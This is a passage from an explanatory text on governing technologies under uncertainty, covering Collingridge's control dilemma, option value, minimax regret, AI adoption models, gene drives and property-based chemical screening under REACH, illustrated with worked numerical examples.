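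Collingridge also blamed dogmatism among experts. He thought experts tend to be too optimistic and too technical, and to serve the large organisations that pay them. Genus and Stirling describe three obstacles he saw to exposing this bias: some interests can afford more expertise than others, a few experts can dominate a field, and official secrecy protects important facts from criticism. The second obstacle is named after Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Collingridge expected experts to disagree rather than become neutral, and he saw nothing wrong with their acting as advocates. This works only if both sides can afford an expert.

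The hedging circle, his name for a trap in energy planning, shows how people can entrench a technology through caution. Planners who rely on power stations that take ten years to build have to forecast demand ten years ahead. They fear blackouts more than idle stations, so they assume demand will grow quickly. Once the stations are ready, electricity is plentiful and customers get used to having it, perhaps by installing electric heating. Demand rises to meet the supply and the forecast looks correct, so the planners do the same again. Smaller stations and energy saving look dangerous to them because they count only shortages as mistakes.

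Forecasts of growth don't always bring about the growth they predict. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy*, the US Energy Information Administration expected the country to have 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. It had 98, about a twelfth of the forecast. The department responsible had expected growth of almost 700 gigawatts in the 1990s alone, but capacity fell slightly. Because the reactors weren't built, demand could not grow to use their output. These were forecasts of nuclear capacity, not of electricity use, but the academy says that many long-range energy models had similar problems.

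### One large power plant or twenty small ones

Suppose an electricity company expects to need 1,000 megawatts (MW) of new capacity. It can build one 1,000 MW plant for £2.0 billion, spread evenly over ten years, or twenty 50 MW units for £120 million each, £2.4 billion in all. It would start two of the small units at the beginning of each year and take two years to build each one.

After three years the company learns that demand will be only a fifth of the forecast, so it needs 200 MW. The comparison of the two plans below assumes that unfinished work is worth nothing and leaves out interest and running costs.

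| | One large plant | Twenty small units |
|---|---|---|
| Spent after three years | £0.60 billion | £0.60 billion |
| Working capacity | none | 200 MW |
| Lost by stopping now | £0.60 billion | £0.12 billion |
| Total spent to get 200 MW | £1.08 billion | £0.60 billion |
| Total spent if the forecast had been right | £2.0 billion | £2.4 billion |

Both plans have cost the same so far. Under the second, the company has finished four units, which supply all the electricity it needs, and loses only what it has spent on two half-built ones. Under the first, its plant is still under construction and would be five times too large. The company can either spend another £1.4 billion to finish it, or abandon it and buy four small units for £0.48 billion, which brings the total to £1.08 billion and takes two more years.

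The large plant becomes harder to abandon as the work goes on. If the bad news had come after eight years, finishing the plant would have cost the company £0.4 billion, less than the £0.48 billion for four small units. Someone could then have honestly and reasonably recommended finishing it, even though starting it had been a mistake, because that would have been the cheapest way to get 200 MW.

If the forecast proves right, the company pays £0.4 billion, or 20%, more for the small units. The extra money buys earlier output as well as protection against low demand. The first two units open in the third year, and eighteen are running when the large plant would have opened, although the last two open a year later. If demand grows faster than expected, the company can start four units a year instead of two. If the first two have a design fault, engineers can correct it in most of the rest, whereas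 they could not test the large plant at full power until it was finished. Whether these advantages are worth £0.4 billion depends on how likely low demand, faster growth and a design fault are.

In a paper advising electricity regulators, Cooper likewise recommends keeping options open by acquiring small assets that a utility can add quickly. He also calls diversity the best insurance. Twenty identical units lack that diversity, so a fault that appears only after fifteen years would affect all of them, just as the power cut at the chemical factory disabled both the alarm and the operator.

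The small units help only if the company acts on the news. If it keeps starting two a year because they are in the budget, it will end up with as much idle capacity as it would have had with the large plant, and will have spent £0.4 billion more.

Some projects, such as bridges, can't be divided into small steps because they are useless until finished. Collingridge thought that people should avoid decisions they can't take in small steps. Genus and Stirling see this advice as a problem for urgent, large-scale efforts such as responding to climate change. They suggest that many small changes can add up to a radical one, but admit that this doesn't fully solve the problem.

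### Who decides that something is a mistake?

In Collingridge's account, the controller of a system also receives its benefits and bears its costs. For most technologies, control, benefits and costs fall to different people. Suppose the regulator lets the electricity company add the lost £0.6 billion to its customers' bills. The mistake then costs the company almost nothing. If the company screens its options by its own costs, it has good reason to choose the large plant, which is cheaper if the forecast is right, because its customers pay for the mistake if the forecast is wrong.

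People may also disagree about whether the decision was a mistake. The company may consider the small units a success because demand matched the forecast, while a family living beside one of the twenty sites may have thought them a mistake from the start. The response time and the control cost both depend on whose view counts, because correction begins only when somebody with power over the decision agrees that it is wrong.

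Collingridge wanted debate about a technology to continue for as long as possible, even after it was entrenched, and to include people whom decision-makers usually leave out. Genus and Stirling's main criticism of his scheme is that he did not say how to work out in advance who will be affected, how to bring those people into the decision, or how to give them real influence when others have more power. Genus and Stirling add that later writers on responsible innovation still struggle with the same problems.

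He came closest to an answer when he said that learning by trial and error requires interest groups to share power, "each having a veto". This would make it harder to start a bad project, but it could also make it harder to stop one if the firm that profits from it can veto the correction. In a scheme that depends on quick correction, it matters a great deal whether the veto applies to starting a project, continuing it or both.

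*Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of control over AI systems, is more specific about what institutions need to correct a problem. People need somewhere to record evidence of the problem and access to the authority responsible for the system. That authority must give a reasoned answer that others can review, and it needs the practical power to carry out its decisions. An advisory panel doesn't meet these conditions if its findings never reach the people who control the contracts. An authority can meet them and still decide to keep a system, provided it records its reasons and can reverse the decision later. People can also challenge the authority's right to decide.

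People can check these conditions before they commit to a technology, just as they can check its lead time. Before the factory fills its tank, the villagers downwind can ask whom to tell if they smell vapour, and whether that person can order the factory to empty the tank. The conditions don't settle who counts as affected.

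## When is a reversible option worth its extra cost?

If demand had matched the forecast, the electricity company's twenty small units would have cost £0.4 billion more than one large plant. Collingridge accepted that flexibility is usually expensive, but he gave no method for deciding how much of it to buy. Croy's 1996 critique focused on this omission.

### Croy's critique

A developer can't spend her whole budget on finding and correcting mistakes, so she has to decide how much to spend. To decide, she needs a rough estimate of what the mistakes will cost and what it will cost to watch for them. A carmaker in 1908 had neither estimate for air pollution. Croy finds it ironic that Collingridge put his hopes in the early years of a technology, because the cost of flexibility is hardest to measure then.

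Croy accepts that mistakes will happen but argues that this alone doesn't justify paying for quick correction, because the mistakes may be rare or trivial. He adds that when a problem is urgent, such as finding a cure for AIDS, people may reasonably choose a less flexible approach that solves it sooner.

He also thinks the advice to keep options open makes no sense if it means keeping as many as possible. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number left is always practically infinite. A town that builds a tram line loses the chance to widen the road but gains the chance to build flats beside the stops. The town wants more good options, but it can't tell which ones are good without the kind of prediction that Collingridge had given up.

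Croy's remark about drawing lots applies only to complete ignorance, and most real choices are made with partial knowledge. He asks whether the electric car still counted as a new technology in 1990, when people could forecast its effects much better than they could forecast the petrol car's in 1908. When knowledge is partial, he recommends developing a varied set of options, some of them easy to correct, and narrowing the set as knowledge improves.

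Croy applied this to teaching software. Some programs made decisions that teachers used to make, and one replaced graduate assistants in marking students' work. Others gave teachers information and left the decisions to them. Croy thought the second kind was easier to correct, because a teacher can adapt to an unusual student at once. He wanted developers to work as hard on the second kind as on the first.

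### What it is worth to decide later

Economists had worked out how to value flexibility before Collingridge's book appeared. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, studied development that permanently destroys a natural area. They found that a choice people can revise after learning more has an extra value, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out.

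Suppose the owner of a forest can clear it for farmland now or wait ten years. Clearing it now would earn her £10 million more over those ten years than keeping it. After that, there is a 70% chance that farmland will be worth £30 million more than the forest, and a 30% chance that the forest will be worth £50 million more than farmland, perhaps because it contains a plant that cures a disease. Averaged over both possibilities, farmland is ahead by

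0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 50 = £6 million.

An owner who ignores what she might learn expects to gain both before and after the ten years are up, so she clears the forest. But if she will find out by then what the forest is worth, she can wait and clear it only if farmland turns out to be better. That gives her an average gain of 0.7 × 30 = £21 million instead of £6 million. The difference is the quasi-option value:

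quasi-option value = E[max *u*] − max E[*u*] = 21 − 6 = £15 million.

Here *u* is the pay-off, E is the probability-weighted average over the possible outcomes, and max means taking the best action. In the first term the owner learns the outcome before choosing, and in the second she chooses first.

If she values a pound in ten years' time at 80p today, the £15 million she would gain by waiting is worth £12 million now. That is more than the £10 million that waiting costs her, so she should wait. If clearing the forest at once would earn her £15 million more in the first ten years, waiting would cost more than it gained, and she should clear it.

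Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, instead reaches the same quantity by averaging the loss from a commitment that the owner may later wish she could undo. The owner has a 30% chance of wanting the forest back and would then be £50 million worse off without it, so her average loss is £15 million, or £12 million in today's money.

The usual cost-benefit rule compares clearing the forest now with never clearing it, and tells the owner to go ahead if the net present value is positive. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, corrects the rule. She should clear it now only if

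net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value.

The simple option value is the value of being able to clear the forest later even if she learns nothing in the meantime, which here is 0.8 × 6 = £4.8 million. The net present value is 10 + 4.8 = £14.8 million. This is positive but less than 12 + 4.8 = £16.8 million, so under the corrected rule she should wait.

The formula resolves Croy's complaint about counting options, because an option adds value only if the owner would choose it in some outcome. But the formula also confirms his main point, since the owner needs pay-offs and probabilities to use it.

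*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility favours caution in more cases than economists generally recognise, but not when people are very unwilling to let their consumption vary from one period to the next.

There is little evidence on how large the quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of forests in Costa Rica. Quasi-option value justified some extra conservation there, but it mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. The effect was much larger in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, where the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75% of what they would pay on average for the improvements. For the lake, the option value was a reason to delay an environmental improvement.

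### Two versions of a coolant

A reversible design can provide some of the same protection without the wait. Suppose a company has invented a coolant that will bring society a net gain of £100 million if it is harmless. If it is harmful, the ordinary version will cause a net loss of £80 million, because it leaks from machines and nobody can recover it. The company could instead sell the coolant in sealed units that it can take back. A harmful coolant would then cause a net loss of £10 million, but the sealed units would cost an extra £*c* million whether or not the coolant is harmful.

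If the two outcomes are equally likely, the ordinary version is worth

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = £10 million

on average, and the sealed version is worth

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 − *c* = 45 − *c*.

The sealed version is therefore better if it costs less than £35 million extra. With a 2% chance of harm, the figures are 96.4 and 97.8 − *c*, so reversibility is worth paying at most £1.4 million for. More generally, it is worth paying for when *c* is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the £70 million that taking the coolant back would save.

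This works only if the ordinary version is worth selling. If it would lose money on average, the alternative to the sealed version is to sell no new coolant, which is worth zero. The table shows average values in millions of pounds.

| Chance of harm | Ordinary version | Sealed version before extra cost | Most that reversibility is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96.4 | 97.8 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 82 | 89 | 7 |
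| 50% | 10 | 45 | 35 |
| 80% | −44 | 12 | 12 |
| 95% | −71 | −4.5 | 0 |

Reversibility is worth the most, about £39 million, when the chance of harm is about 56%, which is where the ordinary version breaks even. It is worth less when harm is very unlikely, because the company will probably never need to take the coolant back, and when harm is very likely, because the company should not sell the coolant in the first place.

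Reversibility is a matter of degree, as *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. The £10 million loss that remains with sealed units reflects this, but the loss is that small only if the company notices the harm in time. If it notices only half the time, and otherwise loses the full £80 million, the average loss from a harmful coolant in sealed units rises to £45 million. At even odds that the coolant is harmful, reversibility is then worth £17.5 million instead of £35 million.

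### Choosing by regret

Minimax regret is a way to compare the options without guessing the chance of harm. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option on the list would have. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

If the coolant is harmless, the best choice is the ordinary version, which brings in £100 million. If it is harmful, the best choice is to sell no new coolant, which costs nothing. The regrets, in millions of pounds, are as follows.

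| | If harmless | If harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Sealed version | *c* | 10 + *c* | 10 + *c* |
| No new coolant | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The company should prefer the sealed version to the ordinary one while 10 + *c* is less than 80, so while *c* is below 70. Above that the rule favours the ordinary version. It never recommends selling no new coolant, because missing out on £100 million would be the largest regret of all. (A rule that looks only at the worst outcome would always recommend it.)

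The threshold of 70 depends on which options are available. If the company cannot choose to sell no new coolant, the sealed version becomes the best choice for a harmful coolant while *c* is below 70. Its largest regret is then *c*, and that of the ordinary version is 70 − *c*, so the rule selects the sealed version only while *c* is below 35. If *c* is 50, the rule selects the sealed version when the company may also decline to sell and the ordinary version when it may not, although it does not select declining in either case. Gray's *Evaluating Choice Under Ignorance* compares eight rules for such choices and finds that only minimax regret changes its ranking of two options in this way.

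This matters to a regulator because a company can halve the amount that the rule would have it pay for reversibility by leaving "do not sell" off its list of options. Declining to sell is usually possible, so it should be on the list, but the company's control over the list is another example of Stirling's point about the power to choose the question.

The rule requires no probabilities, but its result depends on the sizes of the pay-offs. Suppose a filter cuts the ordinary version's loss from £80 million to £20 million. Under the rule, the sealed version is then the better choice only while *c* is below 10. If the loss is £1,000 million instead, the sealed version is the best choice while *c* is below 90, and selling no new coolant is the best choice above that.

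The company knows every possible outcome and what each would cost, but not how likely each one is. Decision theorists call this choosing under complete ignorance. The European Environment Agency calls it uncertainty, and reserves "ignorance" for cases where the outcomes themselves are unknown, as with CFCs in 1960, when nobody could have filled in the "if harmful" column.

Another problem with the standard minimax regret rule is that it assumes people will later find out which outcome was true. A company that decides not to sell a coolant may never learn that the coolant was harmless, so it may never know that it has anything to regret. Bonanno tries to fix this in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*.

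The most serious objection to minimax regret is that it ignores the probability of harm even when people have a good estimate of it. With a 2% chance of harm, a company following the rule would pay up to £70 million for protection worth £1.4 million on average. Minimax regret is more useful as a check when the company has no idea of the odds.

### How good does the prediction have to be?

Croy is right that nobody can justify paying for reversibility without predicting something, but the prediction can be very rough if reversibility is cheap. If the sealed units cost an extra £5 million, they are the best choice whenever the chance of harm is between about 7% and 86%. An expert who put the chance at 8% and one who put it at 80% should therefore both recommend the sealed units.

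A tenfold disagreement at lower probabilities could change the recommendation, because an expert who put the chance of harm at 1% would recommend the ordinary version and one who put it at 10% would not. The choice also depends on the size of the harm. If the ordinary version could cause a loss of £1,000 million, a chance of harm just above 0.5% would justify the sealed units.

The more extra a reversible option costs, the better the forecast needed to justify it. The electricity company's small units cost £0.4 billion more if the forecast is right and £0.48 billion less if demand turns out low after three years. On cost alone, they are worth choosing only if the chance of low demand is above about 45%, and the company would need some evidence that the chance is that high.

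Engineers can get a quotation for sealed units before anyone uses the coolant, so Croy is only partly right that nobody can know the price of flexibility early on. They can't find out how much harm the units will prevent, but they can work out how likely the harm would have to be for the units to pay for themselves, and then check whether similar chemicals have caused harm that often. This takes far less information than a quantitative risk assessment, which needs a full list of accidents and failure rates. It still requires a judgement about which chemicals are similar, and for an entirely new kind of harm there may be no similar chemicals to compare.

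### When waiting is expensive

If the company postpones its coolant for ten years to study it, society goes without the coolant's benefits for that time. The delay is worthwhile only if the company expects to learn something that could change its decision. As the OECD says, waiting gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved.

Waiting can also do irreversible damage. If a government waits for better science before cutting greenhouse gas emissions, the planet keeps warming, and the government may not be able to undo that. But if it cuts emissions now, it may spend money it can't get back, which is a reason to wait. The OECD thinks decision analysis can take account of both, but a government can't work out which of the two to avoid from a rule that simply favours the reversible option.

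Sometimes people can learn about a technology only by using it. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans models a regulator in this position. The more widely people adopt AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but does damage of 3 if it is harmful, and there is a 40% chance that it is. On average the first period brings a loss:

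1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2.

But if everyone uses AI and no harm appears, the regulator knows it is safe and can expect a benefit of 1 in the second period. This has a 60% chance of happening, so its expected value is 0.54 if she discounts the second period by a tenth. Full adoption therefore has an expected gain of 0.34 overall, provided she can withdraw AI if it proves harmful. If she can't, the second period adds an expected loss of 0.18, and full adoption is a mistake. So in Gans's model, reversibility is a reason to adopt sooner.

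Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude more cautiously that society should adopt such technologies gradually. Gans traces the difference to their assumption that people learn about the risks as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. How well that assumption holds depends on the harm. Chemists can measure in a laboratory how long a coolant lasts in air, but researchers can't use a laboratory to learn how a school system will change once every pupil has a chatbot.

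Gans's argument is weaker for very large harms. If the damage were 100 instead of 3, full adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below about 1.9%, compared with 1% if the regulator could learn nothing. He mainly considers harms such as job losses and misinformation, which people can survive and respond to.

The model also makes small trials look almost useless. If 5% of people use AI, there is only a 5% chance of discovering that a harmful system is harmful, and a trial that finds no harm lowers the regulator's estimate of the chance of harm only from 40% to 39%. Yet Gans's newspaper article *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) recommends small-scale experiments. These make sense if the people running them look for harm much harder than ordinary users would, a possibility the model leaves out.

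A regulator who withdraws a technology also needs a replacement. Gans argues that developers tend to concentrate on a few designs, so by the time a harm appears, the leading design may be too far ahead for anyone to switch. He cites nuclear power, where military needs influenced the choice of reactor more than safety or efficiency did. He proposes that governments fund designs the market neglects, which is similar to Croy's varied set of options. Keeping alternatives available also costs money. If the coolant company has to keep an old factory open so that it has something to sell after a recall, *c* should include the cost of the factory.

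## Can a technology be judged by its properties before its effects are known?

If the coolant might do an entirely new kind of harm, the company has no similar chemicals to compare it with. Arnim von Gleich, the German researcher who criticised EFSA for setting unknown unknowns aside, has worked since the late 1980s on a way to judge technologies by their own properties. For the coolant, that means asking how far its effects could reach, whatever they turn out to be, and whether anyone could still stop them.

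Von Gleich uses the term "technology characterisation" for judging a technology by its properties before its effects are known. In *Gene Drives at Tipping Points* (2020), he and Schröder expect people to go on dealing with most harmful effects by trial and error. The method is meant to identify the exceptions, where nobody could correct the error.

### Depth, power and range

Von Gleich starts with the depth of an intervention, which is how directly it acts on the structures that control what happens. A farmer who saves seed from his best plants selects by what he can see, while a geneticist who edits the seed's DNA changes part of what controls how the plant grows. Chemists who build new molecules and physicists who split atoms also intervene deeply. Von Gleich argues that depth gives a technology more power, so that a single use has stronger effects, and more range, so that the effects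 spread further and last longer.

The intensity of an intervention is how much of the technology people use and how often. Reliability is how dependably the technology does what its designers intended. In *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases*, Frieß, von Gleich and Giese (2019) also ask what people could do to limit the damage if the technology failed.

Von Gleich gives range the most weight because he thinks a technology can create ignorance about its own effects. A substance that lasts for decades and travels on the wind reaches far more combinations of climate, chemistry and living things than anyone could examine, while one that breaks down within days, close to the factory, reaches only a few soils and species.

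Suppose a factory releases a tonne a day of a substance that breaks down with a half-life of 5 days. The amount in the environment levels off at about 7 tonnes, and 50 days after the factory stops, only about 7 kilograms are left. If the half-life is 100 years, about 15,400 tonnes build up over 50 years of releases, and about 10,900 tonnes are still there 50 years after the factory stops. These figures don't depend on whether the substance is harmful. But if it is harmful, the longer half-life gives it far more chances to do harm, and stopping production does little to help.

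Because the design creates this kind of ignorance, a different design can reduce it. Chemists can replace the long-lived substance with the short-lived one without knowing what effects either would have had in the Arctic.

A substance that lasts a long time and travels far will encounter more living things, but this doesn't show how likely each encounter is to cause harm. Quartz sand, for example, lasts for millions of years and blows across oceans, and nobody considers that a reason to ban it. Von Gleich partly answers this objection by also counting it against a substance if it does not occur in nature, because living things have had no chance to adapt to it. This is a reasonable clue, although many artificial substances are harmless and many natural ones are harmful.

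### CFCs and their possible substitutes

Manufacturers introduced CFCs in the 1930s as safer substitutes because they were nonflammable and nontoxic. Von Gleich agrees with the European Environment Agency that the persistence and mobility of these artificial gases were reason enough for precaution, even though scientists had hardly explored the stratosphere at the time.

*Indizien und Indikatoren zur Umsetzung des Vorsorgeprinzips* (von Gleich, Pade and Wigger, 2013) names propane and butane as substitutes that break down completely in the atmosphere within days. Both gases catch fire easily, so a company that chose them in the 1930s would have accepted a known fire risk in kitchens to avoid an unknown risk in the wider environment.

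That choice follows from how the three researchers grade concern. Concern is greatest when the consequences could be very far-reaching and almost impossible to correct, as with CFCs. It is lower, though still serious, when people could confine or partly repair the consequences, as with acute toxicity, for which they suggest containment. Concern is low when people could quickly correct any problem, so ordinary good practice is enough.

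On this scale the pesticide factory's tank belongs in the middle grade, although it could kill the people of a village in one night and death cannot be repaired either. The scale is a guide to where ignorance is most dangerous. A regulator who used it to rank all dangers would neglect some of the worst known ones.

### Gene drives and self-limiting versions

Unlike CFCs, which spread by accident, a gene drive is a piece of DNA designed to spread through a wild population. Researchers hope to use gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes, crop pests and invasive species. Nobody had released one when Frieß and colleagues compared the main types in 2019.

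An animal that carries a new gene on one of two matching chromosomes normally passes it to about half of its offspring. The most invasive type of gene drive uses CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. It cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell usually repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. Frieß and colleagues assume that the copying works 98% of the time. The animal then passes the drive to

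(1 + 0.98) / 2 = 99% of its offspring,

so the drive can spread even if it makes its carriers less healthy.

Other drives work by poison and antidote. With Medea, a mother that carries the drive poisons all her eggs, and only offspring that inherit the drive survive, because it includes the antidote. Underdominance uses two poisons and puts the antidote to each next to the gene for the other, so offspring need both pieces. Killer-Rescue puts the poison and antidote genes in separate places in the genome. Offspring that inherit only the poison gene die, so this gene soon disappears from the population. The antidote then gives no advantage, and it disappears too if the gene attached to it is a burden.

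Frieß and colleagues modelled each drive in an infinitely large population, varying the number of animals released and how much the drive weakened them. They measured invasiveness by comparing the cases where the drive took over with those where it died out. The table sets the CRISPR drive at 100, on the assumption that no animals become resistant to it.

| Gene drive | Range | Releases needed | Invasiveness | Suggested remedy |
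|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRISPR | High | Few | 100 | A second drive that overwrites the first |
| Medea | High | Many | 49 | A second Medea drive |
| Underdominance | Low | Many | 28 | Release of wild animals |
| Killer-Rescue | Low | Many | 7 | Release of wild animals |

Drives with a low range are the obvious substitutes for the CRISPR drive, but they need large releases. Killer-Rescue may require two modified animals for every wild one. Insects carrying a gene that kills their offspring disappear from the wild within a few generations, and they have to be released in even larger numbers. According to von Gleich and Schröder, the company Oxitec released up to 54 of them per wild insect before the wild population fell. The substitutes therefore have a lower range but need far greater intensity, and a lasting effect requires repeated releases, which people can stop if they choose.

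Frieß and colleagues stress that nobody has shown that any of the remedies in the table works on a relevant scale. A second drive would need several generations to spread and would leave its own artificial genes in the population. Frieß and colleagues also warn against using their comparison to pick a "safer" drive for release, because it is based on theory and early laboratory results.

The same type of gene drive, Medea, could take over one population and fade from another. In one laboratory population, where a quarter of the flies carried the drive at the start, it reached every fly within 10 to 12 generations. But five of eight strains of a fly that attacks cherries already had some resistance to the drive's poison. *Threshold Dependent Gene Drives in the Wild* (Backus and Delborne, 2019) uses Medea as its example of a drive that spreads only above a certain frequency, and argues that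 the drive could look safe yet become highly risky if managers ignored uncertainty about ecological conditions.

### Looking at the system as well

A technology's range sometimes depends on its surroundings as well as its own properties. A chemist can estimate how long a gas lasts in air from a few reactions, but a geneticist can't tell how far a gene drive will spread without knowing something about the wild population it will enter. Collingridge's claim that people can judge flexibility from the system itself is weak for the same reason.

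Von Gleich therefore also analyses the systems that a technology might affect. He and his colleagues describe three ways people can cause damage they can't correct. They can make countless small interventions, each fairly harmless, whose effects add up. They can disturb a system that was already fragile, or intervene so powerfully that even a robust system gives way. Technology characterisation mainly guards against powerful interventions.

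In one version of the analysis, analysts start with a particular disturbance and ask how much of it will reach the system, how sensitive the system is and how well it can adapt. In the other, they look for weak points without assuming any particular disturbance. For example, a forest full of dead wood is prone to fire whether the spark comes from lightning or a cigarette.

The second version also suggests preparing for unknown harms by strengthening whatever they might affect. A town with two separate water sources can close one if a chemical turns up in it, even one that nobody had heard of when the town dug the wells. However, analysing a whole ecosystem takes much more work than measuring a half-life, and it requires first knowing roughly where people will use the technology.

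### Properties that are enough for high concern

For genetically modified organisms, including those with gene drives, von Gleich lists properties that he thinks should count as reasons for high concern even before anyone has shown a specific harm:

- great technological power combined with poor reliability;
- the ability to reproduce and spread unaided, especially by beating the normal odds of inheritance;
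- high genetic fitness, which helps the organism to compete;
- invasiveness, or a low threshold for taking over a population;
- persistence over time;
- mobility;
- the ability to breed with related wild organisms;
- the ability to pass genes to unrelated organisms.

He models this proposal on REACH, the European Union's main law on chemicals, adopted in 2006. Under REACH, a substance can be "of very high concern" because it causes cancer, damages genes or harms reproduction. It can also qualify because it is persistent, bioaccumulative (it builds up in living things) and toxic. A substance that is *very* persistent and *very* bioaccumulative qualifies even if nobody has shown that it is toxic.

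Annex XIII of the law sets the limits. A substance counts as persistent if its half-life exceeds the limit in any one of the places listed. Accumulation is measured by the bioconcentration factor, which is the substance's concentration in an aquatic animal, such as a fish, divided by its concentration in the surrounding water.

| Measure | Limit if the substance is also toxic | Limit without evidence of toxicity |
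|---|---|---|
| Half-life in sea water | 60 days | 60 days |
| Half-life in fresh or estuary water | 40 days | 60 days |
| Half-life in marine sediment | 180 days | 180 days |
| Half-life in fresh or estuary sediment | 120 days | 180 days |
| Half-life in soil | 120 days | 180 days |
| Bioconcentration factor | 2,000 | 5,000 |

A substance with a half-life of 150 days in soil and a bioconcentration factor of 3,000 qualifies only if it is also toxic, whereas one with a half-life of 200 days and a factor of 6,000 qualifies whether or not it is toxic. Once a substance qualifies, officials can start a process that may require firms to get authorisation before using it.

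Von Gleich and his colleagues admire the rule because it takes ignorance into account instead of waiting for research to remove it. They cite an estimate that thoroughly testing all existing nanomaterials would take 34 to 53 years.

They also think the rule reflects the lessons of CFCs, but CFCs would not have met its criteria. These gases are extremely persistent, but they build up only slightly in living things, with a bioconcentration factor far below 5,000. The rule suits pollutants that collect in the fat of fish and seals. To identify CFCs by their properties, a regulator would have to consider how far they travel.

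### A filter for new chemicals

*The precautionary principle* (Renn, Stirling and Müller-Herold, 2004) describes a project for the European Commission that tested screening by properties and included distance. The project team designed two filters, each of which grades a chemical as low, medium or high on two properties. A filter stops the chemical (red) if one grade is high and the other is at least medium. It lets the chemical pass (green) if neither grade is high and at least one is low. Any other combination is yellow, which means the chemical needs a closer look.

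One filter, named after Pandora's box, combines a chemical's half-life with its range, the distance a typical molecule travels before it breaks down. The other, for bioaccumulation, combines half-life with how much better the chemical dissolves in octanol than in water. Octanol is an oily alcohol that stands in for fat. The half-lives are averages across air, surface water and soil, so they can't be compared directly with the limits in REACH.

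| Filter | Property | Low up to | High above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandora | Range | 340 km | 8,600 km |
| Pandora | Half-life | 9 days | 50 days |
| Bioaccumulation | Preference for octanol over water | about 6 to 1 | about 20,000 to 1 |
| Bioaccumulation | Half-life | 9 days | 243 days |

The Pandora filter stops a CFC with a half-life of decades if its range exceeds 340 km. The factory's toxic liquid would probably pass both filters if it broke down within a week. This is acceptable because the team built the filters for worldwide threats, and a chemical that passes still has to go through ordinary risk assessment.

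The team tried the filters on 79 chemicals. Thirty-five were the organic chemicals that American industry produces in the largest volumes, and they represented chemicals that pose no large-scale threat. The other 44 came from three international agreements: the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases and the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants. All 44 received at least one red. None of the 35 high-volume chemicals received a red; 30 passed both filters as green, and the other five received one or two yellows.

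The separation is perfect, but the team had used a search algorithm to find the cut-offs that best separated these same chemicals. With eight cut-offs to adjust, a good fit is much weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Renn and colleagues disclose the calibration but report no test on chemicals that weren't used in it. The sample also made the task easier, since governments had put pollutants on the Stockholm list partly because they were persistent. The result shows that a few simple properties can reproduce decisions that took governments decades, but not how many dangerous chemicals with unusual properties the filters would miss.

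It is also weak evidence about false alarms. Even if the 35 had been a fresh random sample of harmless chemicals, finding no reds would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 8%. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 new chemicals are a worldwide threat and the filters catch them all. At 8%, they would also stop 79 of the 990 others, so almost nine in ten of the chemicals they stopped would be harmless. The true rate may be much lower, but showing that would require testing the filters on new chemicals.

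The filters are still attractive as an early check because they take little effort to apply. A chemist could estimate the properties of a molecule that exists only on paper, run it through both filters and choose a different structure before making any of it. A false alarm at that stage might waste an afternoon, while a later one might lead a company to abandon a factory it had already built.

### Is depth a good guide, and what does a false alarm cost?

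Depth is the most disputable part of von Gleich's scheme because it does not always match range. Settlers who released rabbits in Australia altered no genes, yet the rabbits spread across much of the continent. Drug companies make insulin with genetically engineered bacteria, a deep intervention, but keep the bacteria in closed tanks. Von Gleich also counts using radiation to breed new plant varieties as deep, although a radiation-bred barley is about as likely to stay in its field as any other barley.

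He replies that people who reject depth can still use his other criteria. They can, since regulators can examine persistence, mobility and self-propagation without any theory of what is deep. But if range alone would lead to the same decision, depth adds little. He and his colleagues see depth as most useful when nobody yet knows how far the effects will travel. In that case it may be a good reason to investigate a technology, though not to ban it, judging by the insulin tanks.

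People who judge by hazard may also reject useful things they could have used safely. For example, persistence is harmful in a pesticide but useful in the insulation of a buried cable. Von Gleich and his colleagues accept that their indicators can raise false alarms and miss real dangers, and they want better evidence, such as toxicity tests, to override the indicators once it is available. They also don't think ignorance alone can justify a moratorium.

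Company representatives on a German government commission on nanotechnology, which met from 2006 to 2011, feared that the public would permanently shun a material once officials had provisionally called it worrying, even if tests later cleared it. Von Gleich and his colleagues call this fear justified. The commission's first report linked its criteria to low, medium and high concern and to measures for each. Its final report gave more detailed criteria but dropped this link, which von Gleich and his colleagues regret. Without it, a company could learn that its material was mobile and persistent but not know what it was expected to do about it.

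Von Gleich would allow exceptions where the benefits are large and alternatives scarce, so he would accept a medicine more readily than a new food ingredient. Substitution is easiest when the worrying property is only a side effect. A coolant, for example, has to absorb heat but doesn't need to last for a century after use. By contrast, some nanoparticles can carry drugs into the brain because they cross barriers that stop other particles, so a version that couldn't cross them would be useless. Similarly, limiting the spread of a gene drive against malaria makes it easier to stop, but may also leave more of the mosquitoes that carry the disease.

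## What makes a design inherently safe?

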